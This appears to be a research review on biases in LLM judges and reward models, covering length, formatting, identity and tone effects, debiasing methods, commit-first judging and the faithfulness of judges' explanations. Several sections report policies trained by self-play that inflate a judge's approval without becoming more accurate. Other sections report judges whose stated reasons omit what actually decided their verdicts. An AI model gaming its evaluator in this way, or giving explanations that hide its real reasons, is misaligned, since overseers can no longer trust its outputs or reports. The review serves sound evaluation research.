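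The two reasoning judges look worst on the length test. When the wrong answer was made longer and the right one shorter, o4-mini changed 30.5% of its correct verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 changed 22.5%, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. The test has 291 pairs, so each rate has a standard error of 2 or 3 points. The difference between o4-mini and Kimi-K2-Instruct is too large to be chance, and the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct probably is too. Perhaps a judge that writes down each answer's merits finds more to write about in a longer answer, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

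The ranking is different for formatting. The reasoning judges have rates of 14% and 18%, lower than every scalar model in the study, but Kimi-K2-Instruct is again lower than both. The reasoning judges do better than Kimi-K2-Instruct on the biases that don't involve style. Swapping the order of the answers overturned 25.4% of Kimi's correct verdicts and only 8% to 9% of theirs. The claim about majority opinion overturned 22.6% of Kimi's, 15.1% of DeepSeek-R1's and 8.8% of o4-mini's. Reasoning may well help a judge disregard a stray remark or the order of the answers, which would be useful, but the overall rate seems to show a different effect.

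The comparison with scalar models also suggests that training data affects the rate. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on curated data, have half the rate of most older scalar models (20.6 to 26.6). One of them, built on Qwen3-8B, has a rate of 12.5 on length, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B has a rate of 41.2 when prompted to act as a judge.

Including the two identity biases makes the scalar models look somewhat worse than they would on style alone. On the other seven biases, Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 9.5 to 9.7, Kimi-K2-Instruct 7.6, Claude 7.7, and the two reasoning judges about 12. The identity tests are also hard to interpret, because an AI system that opens an answer about decimals with "I am black" has written something false and irrelevant, and a judge could mark it down for that without prejudice. A neutral opening such as "I am tall" would have served as a control.

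### How much of the rate is noise

Some verdicts would change after any rewrite. The bias sensitivity rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so these unstable verdicts raise it even when the style has no systematic effect. A later version of the study also reports changes from wrong to right, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this problem. If an edit had no systematic effect, roughly equal numbers of verdicts would change each way. The net loss of accuracy is the number of right-to-wrong changes minus the number of wrong-to-right changes, divided by the number of pairs.

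| Judge | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,504 | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 4,504 | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 4,504 | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,504 | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3,004 | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3,004 | 270 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 3,004 | 499 | 230 | 9.0 |
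| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4,504 | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |

For Claude, the number of changes in the opposite direction is about three quarters of the number that its rate counts as bias. The proportion is 57% for o4-mini and only 11% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The rate is therefore reasonably useful for identifying badly biased judges but poor for ranking the best ones. Kimi-K2-Instruct and o4-mini have almost the same overall rate, but o4-mini loses twice as much accuracy.

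Random sampling of the judge's text can't be the only source of this instability, because a scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, yet the newer Skywork models changed 200 and 243 wrong verdicts to right ones. The rewrites must have altered something else that affects these models' scores, such as the wording or the amount of information. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining net loss could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

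### Gemini as a filter

Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer better. To catch this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and kept only the pairs where its verdict matched the original human label. They applied this filter to the nine biases that involve rewriting or an identity prefix.

This procedure could favour judges that resemble Gemini, because it kept only pairs on which Gemini chose correctly. If Gemini preferred a long wrong answer, the procedure removed that pair, and a similar judge would probably have failed on it too.

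The number of surviving pairs suggests that this happened. An identity prefix leaves the rest of the answer unchanged and can hardly change which answer is better, yet the filter removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs, compared with only 21% of the pairs rewritten for emotional tone. Gemini must have disagreed with the human raters before the prefix was added, reacted to the prefix, or both.

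The results show no sign that filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a reasoning model, helped the other reasoning judges. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do worse than Kimi-K2-Instruct on the nine filtered biases and better only on the three unfiltered ones. This isn't a clean test, because the filtered and unfiltered biases are also of different types, but a filter that favoured reasoning judges could hardly explain why they do badly on length.

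The filter may also make the net losses in the table smaller than the true loss of accuracy. It kept pairs in which the better answer was still recognisable after the rewrite, which tends to make the edited pairs easier than the originals. Some of the changes from wrong to right may come from that.

Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and judged that the better answer was still better in 97 of them, including all 16 length pairs. The labels seem sound, although the students could see the original labels, which may have influenced them. Their check didn't cover the pairs that Gemini removed.

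### Training a judge on misleading styles

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges of both kinds to resist these features. They had GPT-4o write new wrong answers that contain subtle errors and prominently display one of the features. GPT-4o also checked that the chosen answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material. In one pair that passed, the question is "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky", the chosen answer is 4 in a spooky voice, and the new wrong answer gives the result as "undoubtedly" 666. The check rejected a pair in which a user wants an argument, because the new answer, meant to be worse, was a useful guide to debating.

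The generative judge first imitated about 100 pieces of GPT-4o's reasoning per bias. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and a deduction of 0.5 for a badly formatted one. The scalar model learned from a loss that compares the chosen answer with all the wrong answers at once:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃/τ) ) ]

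Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the original wrong answer, s̃ that of each added wrong answer, and τ a constant set to 0.5. Without the added answers and with τ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the original wrong one but ties with a padded one, the loss is 0.018 without the padded answer and 0.702 with it, so nearly all of the training update comes from the padded answer.

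| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Bias sensitivity rate | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, before training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 37.1 |
| Generative, trained without the new answers | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 61.8 | 53.4 |
| Generative, trained with them | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| Scalar, trained without the new answers | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
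| Scalar, trained with them | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 58.3 |

Without the new answers, the generative judge's rate is 10 points lower than the scalar model's, but with them the gap is 1.4 points. A scalar model built on Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 9.3, lower than either. The generative figures cover 12 biases and the scalar figures cover nine, so small differences between them mean little, but a model clearly doesn't need reasoning to get a low rate on this benchmark.

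In one variation, Zhou and colleagues replaced the imitation stage with one that taught the judge to give its verdict immediately, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The resulting judge behaved more like a direct classifier. Its rate of sensitivity to style was 14.3, compared with 10.8 to 14.1 for judges that had first imitated the reasoning of one of three models. It scored 51.0 on RM-Bench, while the others scored 59.3 to 60.8. In this experiment, learning to reason raised accuracy by at least 8 points but lowered sensitivity to style by at most 3.5.

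Oddly, the trained judges do about 5 points better on the edited pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the added features would do equally well on both, apart from the filter's effect. But in both the new training answers and the seven style tests, the prominent feature always belongs to a wrong answer, so a judge can succeed by treating confidence or careful formatting as evidence of error. Testing whether the trained judges do this would require the opposite edit, in which the correct answer gains the feature, similar to RM-Bench's easy comparisons.

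The training also lowered JudgeBench scores by about 4 points for both kinds of judge, and training on a larger share of the new answers made the generative judge worse on most general benchmarks.

### Correcting a scalar model after training

A developer might be able to subtract style bias from the score if it is only an unwanted term. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared several ways to do this without retraining the model in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their own method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, the method sets each of those neurons to its median activity. An older method fits a curve that predicts the score from the answer's length alone, then subtracts the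 prediction.

They tested both on two older scalar models, GRM and FsfairX. The last two columns are calculated from their RM-Bench results, using the same approximation as before.

| Model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GRM, length curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
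| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| FsfairX, length curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 | 0.54 | −0.30 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method doesn't sacrifice easy accuracy to gain hard accuracy. This is true mainly because the method changes so little. The style gap shrinks by 2 points for GRM and grows slightly for FsfairX, where the tuning procedure selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.

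The length curve has a much larger effect. It almost eliminates GRM's style gap and turns FsfairX's into a strong preference for plain answers, which explains FsfairX's hard accuracy of 80.1. Neither model gets better at detecting errors, since d falls slightly for both. Simple arithmetic on the scores can therefore remove a style gap without any reasoning or improvement in judgement, which is a reason not to read too much into a small gap in a reasoning judge.

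Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that some newer scalar models overshoot even without correction. They had a small Llama model solve school mathematics problems many times and collected a correct and a wrong solution to each, both about 180 words long. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at either length.

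| Scalar model | Correct answer short | Correct answer long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The old DeBERTa model can't tell right from wrong at equal length and mostly picks the longer solution. The newer models have the opposite problem and often reject a correct solution because it is wordy. (The small Llama model may have introduced mistakes while expanding its solutions, in which case part of the penalty is deserved.)

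JudgeBiasBench can't detect this fault, because the long answer in its length test is always the wrong one. On that test, 38.2% of the second model's correct verdicts changed to favour longer, wrong answers, which looks like a strong preference for length. But the same model penalises length heavily on the mathematics problems. The direction of a reward model's length bias therefore depends on the task and on what the extra words contain.

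The correction that Fein and colleagues propose works on the representation h from which the scalar head computes its score. They average this representation over long correct answers and over short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then remove that component:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the head computes the score as w · h, the new score is the old one minus (w · p)(p · h). Here w · p measures how much the model rewards or punishes wordiness, and p · h measures how wordy the answer is. The correction therefore works whether the model favors or penalizes wordy answers, which a fixed penalty on length can't do. It restored most of the lost accuracy in two of the three newer models above, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3. When the models chose among 64 solutions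 to a mathematics problem, the correction raised their average accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8.

The same technique also reduced the effect of tone. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction removed nearly all of that loss.

This correction failed for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise judge correctly, they preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and its agreement with right users fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues suggest that such unwanted features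 are entangled with signs of quality and with one another, so correcting one may redirect the bias instead of removing it.

### When the request calls for a style

All of these tests treat style as irrelevant, but it often matters. A lawyer drafting a document and a youth worker preparing a talk may both ask what armed robbery is, and the best answer for one is a poor answer for the other.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 items, each with four answers to the same question that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the request, each making a different answer the most suitable. In one item, about armed robbery, one request is for a precise definition for legal papers, and the matching answer is terse and formal. Another is for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention, and the matching answer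 is long and casual. For mathematics and code, automatic checks confirmed that the answers were correct, so the choice depends on style alone.

A reward model that ignored style would fail this test because it would rank the four answers in the same order whatever the request. For any two answers, one request favours the first and another favours the second, so the model would be right about a pair exactly half the time. It would pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time. The ideal judge therefore gives style considerable weight when the user has asked for a specific style, but no weight against correctness when the user has expressed no preference.

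Zhou and Li also measured consistency by paraphrasing each request twice and counting how often a reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings.

| Reward model | How it judges | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency | Pairs, chat | Pairs, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 | 72.2 | 65.6 |
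| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | probability of "yes" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | score from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 63.6 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | score from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 59.3 | 43.0 |

The 8B scalar model matches a generative judge almost 30 times its size and is far more consistent. Zhou and Li reasonably conclude that scalar models offer the best balance of accuracy and consistency. But consistency is meaningful only alongside accuracy well above 50%, because the imaginary model that ignores the request would be perfectly consistent.

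Even the best models choose the right answer from four only half the time. The Skywork model that resists misleading styles fairly well on JudgeBiasBench is also the best scalar model here, so resisting an irrelevant style doesn't seem to conflict with recognising a requested one.

Zhou and Li also report that generative judges do much worse on writing tasks, where the answers average 1,454 tokens, and suggest that the longer texts distract them. Judges that score answers from 1 to 10 do 12 to 16 points worse on writing than on chat, while the large judges that rank all four answers together do 5 to 7 points worse, about the same as the scalar model. Ties may explain much of this difference, because two polished stories can easily both get an 8 and the benchmark counts a tie as a wrong verdict. That would also explain how DeepSeek-V3.2 could score 43% on writing, below the 50% that a judge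 would get by ignoring the request.

The 24 configurations don't include a judge trained like RM-R1. Such a judge might do well on RMGAP, because it can write down what the user asked for and check each answer against it.

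## Why answering the question first changes the verdict

Most judges read the candidate answers before they write anything, and those answers can distort their reasoning. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary maths problems it could solve when asked directly. They tested it on ten maths questions, each with answers from two weak models, and showed it every pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 verdicts. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times, but its own solution often repeated the same mistake as the answers it was grading. When it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

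This effect is anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge's own working towards it. With twenty verdicts, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could be due to chance, but a much larger experiment followed in 2026.

### The self-play experiment

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge without a reference answer tends to score how plausible an answer looks, and that training can exploit this. The main experiment uses Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round of training, the model writes four answers to each of 128 questions, then judges each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, accepting those that score 0.5 or more. A program pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, and DPO trains the model to prefer the accepted ones.

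A separate program compares each final answer with the official one. Neither the judge nor the training uses the result, so it shows whether the judge's approval is rising without accuracy improving.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy weak by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short structured answer. On the 1,319 test questions, the 4B model's accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after it, but the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. In one of the three runs, the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 65% to 91%. In a control, Zhou rewarded agreement with the official answer instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's approval did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward and not from the training algorithm.

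The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With accuracy at 20.9%, the limit is 79.1 points, and the observed gap was 73.5. When the same model could reason at length, it got 83.6% of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that setting, but there were far fewer of them.

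### The independence bound

Commit-first judging makes the judge state its own answer before it uses the candidate. If a program then accepts the candidate only when the two answers match, the false-positive rate has a ceiling. Call the judge's answer S, the candidate's answer A and the correct answer G, and take a case in which the candidate is wrong:

1. The program accepts the candidate only if S = A.
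2. The candidate is wrong, so A ≠ G. If S = A, then S ≠ G as well, which means that the judge has also got the problem wrong.
3. The probability of accepting a wrong candidate is therefore no greater than the probability that the judge is wrong:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

Solving accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong. Independence matters because it lets an experimenter measure that accuracy in a separate test that shows the judge no candidate. If seeing the candidate makes the judge's own answer worse, the ceiling from that test no longer applies.

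Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems when it can work them out, so the ceiling on its rate of accepting wrong answers is 0.07, or as high as 0.09 if all its mistakes fall on problems that the policy also got wrong. The actual rate should be lower, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the candidate. That is less likely on a word problem, which has many possible wrong numbers, than on a yes/no question, where two wrong answers always match.

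| How Qwen3-4B judged answers after self-play | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring prompt | 0.89 |
| Told to recompute before scoring | 0.719 |
| Commits to an answer first, candidate in view | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate | 0.010 |

The first three rows use 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so a rate of 0.719 means about 64 false acceptances and 0.012 means one. The last row uses the full test set, on which the blind solver also accepted 97% of the correct answers.

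The recomputing judge's rate is ten times the ceiling, which Zhou takes as proof of anchoring. The excess also implies that at least 0.84 nats of information (2 × (0.719 − 0.07)²), or about 1.2 bits, passes from the candidate into the judge's answer. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. But both conclusions assume that the judge solved the problem and then compared the answers, as the prompt told it to.

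### How the two prompts differ

The ordinary prompt already instructs the judge to solve the problem independently. It requires a correctness score, a reasoning score and an explanation, in at most 256 tokens. The recompute prompt adds instructions to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. The verdict is still a score that the judge assigns.

The commit-first prompt also shows the judge the candidate, but the judge must write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. The program accepts the candidate only if it matches that result.

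Zhou describes the two conditions as differing only in whether the judge commits to an answer first, but the rule for accepting a candidate's answer changes too. A recomputing judge could work out 42 and still give a high score to a candidate that says 36, whereas the commit-first rule fails that candidate automatically. The recomputing judge may also have given its score before writing any working, because the required format lists the score before the explanation.

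The commit-first results also raise doubts about how much the candidate answer anchored the judge. With the candidate in view, the judge still committed to the correct answer 97% of the time, so wrong candidates hardly affected its working. The judge may have improved mainly because its verdict had to follow from the answer it wrote down. A cleaner test would give the recomputing judge the same space to work out its answer and apply the same matching rule to that answer. The experiment strongly supports commit-first judging as a method, but it is weaker evidence that anchoring caused the original failures.

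### Replications and the limits of the judge's ability

The improvement also appears in other model families. When Llama-3.1-8B judged by plausibility, it accepted correct answers 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and committing to its own answer first raised that difference to 91 points. Zhou also repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, and the judge's approval became inflated in three of five runs. On the answers from two of those runs, an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers. The same model accepted 0.5% and 1.0% when it first solved the problems without seeing those answers, though for this it had reasoning switched on and could use up to 2,048 tokens.

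The blind solver's verdict also worked as a training reward. Over three runs with the Qwen policy, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

Results on code were more modest. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, chose the one a judge rated highest, and ran hidden unit tests on it. When the 1.7B model judged its own work, its approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points with one program and by 59 points with 16. Sketching an algorithm before judging cut an 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64 because most of that model's solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

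### Why adding more judges does not solve the problem

Adding judges helps much less if they all respond to the same signs of plausibility. Suppose three judges each accept a plausible wrong answer 90% of the time and an implausible one 10% of the time, and half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Because they respond to the same signal, the figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 72.9%.

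Real judges from three model families behave similarly:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their mistakes were unrelated | 24% | 47% |

Before training, the panel's shared mistakes nearly doubled its false-positive rate. After training, shared mistakes added only 8 points, because the individual judges had become so lenient on these answers that the panel would have accepted almost half of them even if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated.

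Training directly against the panel increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou proves that if every judge responds to the same signal, making wrong answers more plausible never lowers their chance of acceptance under any voting rule where extra approvals can only help an answer. A judge that solves the problem itself can avoid this, because its verdict doesn't depend on how plausible the candidate answer looks.

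### How far the result applies to style

An answer can seem plausible for reasons other than its style. The wrong answers that Qwen's judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a preference for length can't explain why it accepted them. They were cleanly structured but had faulty arithmetic. In the Gemma runs with inflated approval, however, the outputs got longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. A judge with no style gap on RM-Bench could still accept a short, tidy solution with a wrong number in it.

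Commit-first judging should nevertheless remove most style bias from questions with one checkable answer. The matching rule uses only the final answer, so a one-line solution and a page of Markdown get the same verdict if they reach the same number. Style could still matter if it influenced the judge's own working, which Zhou did not test. The rule also does not assess other qualities of an answer, such as whether the explanation is sound.

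The main experiment is unusually favourable to the method. The same 4B model is right 21% of the time as a policy with its reasoning suppressed and 93% of the time as a solver, so most of the policy's mistakes are on problems the judge can easily solve. If the policy could also reason, its remaining mistakes would tend to be on problems that are hard for the judge too. A judge that solves only 40% of those has a ceiling of 0.60, and it will also reject correct answers it can't reproduce.

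Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that the benefit of answering first depends on the judge's ability. They asked 11 judges to mark single answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Even on questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when marking wrong answers. Giving a judge its own earlier answer as a reference worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only if the judge could solve more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets.

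### Judges that compare two answers

Zhou's judges accept or reject one answer, while RM-Bench and most reasoning judges compare two. Committing to an answer first can still help in a comparison. If that answer matches only one candidate, the judge picks that candidate. If it matches neither, the judge must choose on some other basis, and style can influence the verdict again. When one candidate is correct and the judge solves 93% of the questions, style could affect at most 7% of the verdicts, compared with up to half if the judge solves 50%.

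RM-R1's solve-first prompt for maths has no such matching rule, so nothing forces the judge's verdict to follow from its solution.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several prompts on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the wrong answer tends to look attractive. The figures are averages over 11 open models and both orders of the answers.

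| What the judge does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives a verdict immediately | 61.7 |
| Explains its reasoning first | 60.1 |
| Writes its own answer first and uses it as a reference | 66.7 |
| Uses GPT-4o's answer in the same way | 66.3 |
| Follows a more detailed prompt, with no reference | 67.8 |
| Analyses each answer separately, then compares them | 71.5 |
| Uses GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions | 74.9 |

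Reasoning alone did not help these models, but having them write an answer first added 5 points. A stronger model's answer was no better until the prompt included instructions for using it. Those instructions also direct the judge to prefer brief answers and discourage anything beyond the reference. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalising padding, which would help on pairs that include a polished wrong answer.

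### What could replace a committed answer in chat

An open-ended question has no single final answer to match, and Zhou leaves such questions to future work. The closest substitute is a reference answer, written before the judge sees the candidates. On MT-Bench's chat questions, Shi and colleagues' best reference prompt raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 76.7. Strong judges also gained less from references. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.4 without a reference, 86.8 with its own answer as the reference and 88.4 with one that humans had corrected.

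Reference answers can matter more for complex tasks. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged 720 human-labelled samples. It agreed with the labels 92.2% of the time when given reference answers and 80.8% without them.

But a reference can also mislead the judge. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges received deliberately false solutions to physics problems. Every model then marked less accurately than it had with no solution, and some correct student answers got almost no marks. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which a judge's own knowledge overrides the reference. References could also introduce a style bias. With one prompt that Shi and colleagues tested, the judge has to match answers to the reference in style as well as meaning, so a long Markdown reference might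 favour long Markdown answers.

Fact checks would commit the judge to something narrower than a full answer. For the question about Schrödinger's cat, a judge could look up which principle the thought experiment illustrates before reading either answer. In a related approach, *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses retrieved material to write yes/no criteria for medical answers, each weighted from −10 to 10 by clinical importance. The evaluation measures how complete the criteria are and how well they separate answers, but it doesn't test for style bias.

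A rubric fixed in advance stops the judge from choosing criteria that suit the more elaborate answer. EvalPlanner, from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), writes its plan before its verdict, but its input contains both answers, so they may influence the plan.

Rubrics can also be biased toward style from the start. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one criterion for correctness and two for style, all weighted equally. The correct answer, "Canberra", meets only the first and scores 1/3, while a wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3. With weights of 10, 1 and 1, the correct answer would score 10/12 and the wrong one 2/12. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics written by language models often contain unnecessary criteria, which may dilute the essential ones.

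The method tries to remove such criteria. For each proposed criterion, a language model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits that answer to satisfy it. The criterion is kept only if another model prefers the edited version and a second comparison also supports it. This should remove many pointless requirements, but a comparison model biased toward headings could still approve a criterion that asks for them.

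An exam-grading experiment suggests that the reference answer matters more than the criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 questions, Lin removed parts of the grading guide and measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guide, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks without the official answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise found that scores cluster near the top of the scale when judges have no reference.

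With the full guide, increasing a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6% of full marks, and Lin found no preference for longer answers. A good reference can therefore provide much of the benefit that developers hope to get from reasoning. But references are least available where they would be most useful for judging chat. The exam boards, for example, publish no official answers for essays and translations.

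## Whether a judge's written reasons show what decided its verdict

When a chat question has no reference answer, developers often read a judge's explanation to decide whether to trust its verdict. But a language model can give a plausible reason that isn't what decided the verdict. A judge that picked the longer of two answers may praise that answer as more complete, and the explanation alone can't show whether completeness or length decided the verdict.

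An experiment can. If changing only an irrelevant feature systematically changes the verdicts, the experimenter can check whether the explanations mention that feature.

### Labels that change verdicts

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added invented labels stating who wrote each text (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when it was written (1950 or 2025), then swapped the labels.

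None of the judges' explanations mentioned the date or source labels, although the labels shifted their verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% when the dates were swapped. This is a net shift of 30 points, so the labels changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. The largest effects of the source labels were 18 points for GPT-4o (expert over unknown, ELI5) and 22 for Gemini (human over language model, stories). The other source effects ranged from 3 to 16 points, and the smallest could be due to chance.

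The prompt makes that zero less surprising. It told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, so citing the date would have departed from the instructions. It also asked for the chosen answer before the reason, so the explanation came too late to influence the verdict. The experiment shows that explanations written afterwards can hide a bias, but it doesn't test reasoning that comes first. The date may also be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, in which case the judge's only fault was not mentioning it.

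A follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Some explanations did mention the labels:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | stories | 71 | 0% |
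| Qwen3-235B | education | stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |

Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity although it barely affected the verdicts, and rarely mentioned education on the stories, where it had a very large effect. Explanations are thus unreliable both when they mention a label and when they omit it. Across all judges and labels, explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time on ELI5 and only 2% on the stories, the more subjective task, even though the average shift was larger on the stories.

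### Length and confident tone

These labels are statements placed outside the answers, not part of their style, so the results don't show how judges explain a preference for length or formatting. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran the closest test of that in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They had a language model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so that neither was better. They then padded one with redundant text or gave it a more assertive tone. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries under three prompts. The ranges below cover the five judges.

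| Prompt | Shift to padded summary (points) | Explanations that echo padding | Shift to assertive summary (points) | Explanations that echo tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and brief explanation | 4–11 | 30–55% | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Judge by four named criteria | 9–14 | 48–70% | 8–14 | 50–70% |
| Record evidence, then score from it | 0–2 | 15–26% | 0–2 | 18–26% |

An explanation "echoes" a feature if its language fits that feature. Tapwal and colleagues expected judges to praise padding as "detail" and assertiveness as "precision". The measure therefore detects signs of the bias in reasons that sound like judgements of content, as the sceptical hypothesis predicts, and doesn't count admissions that length decided the verdict.

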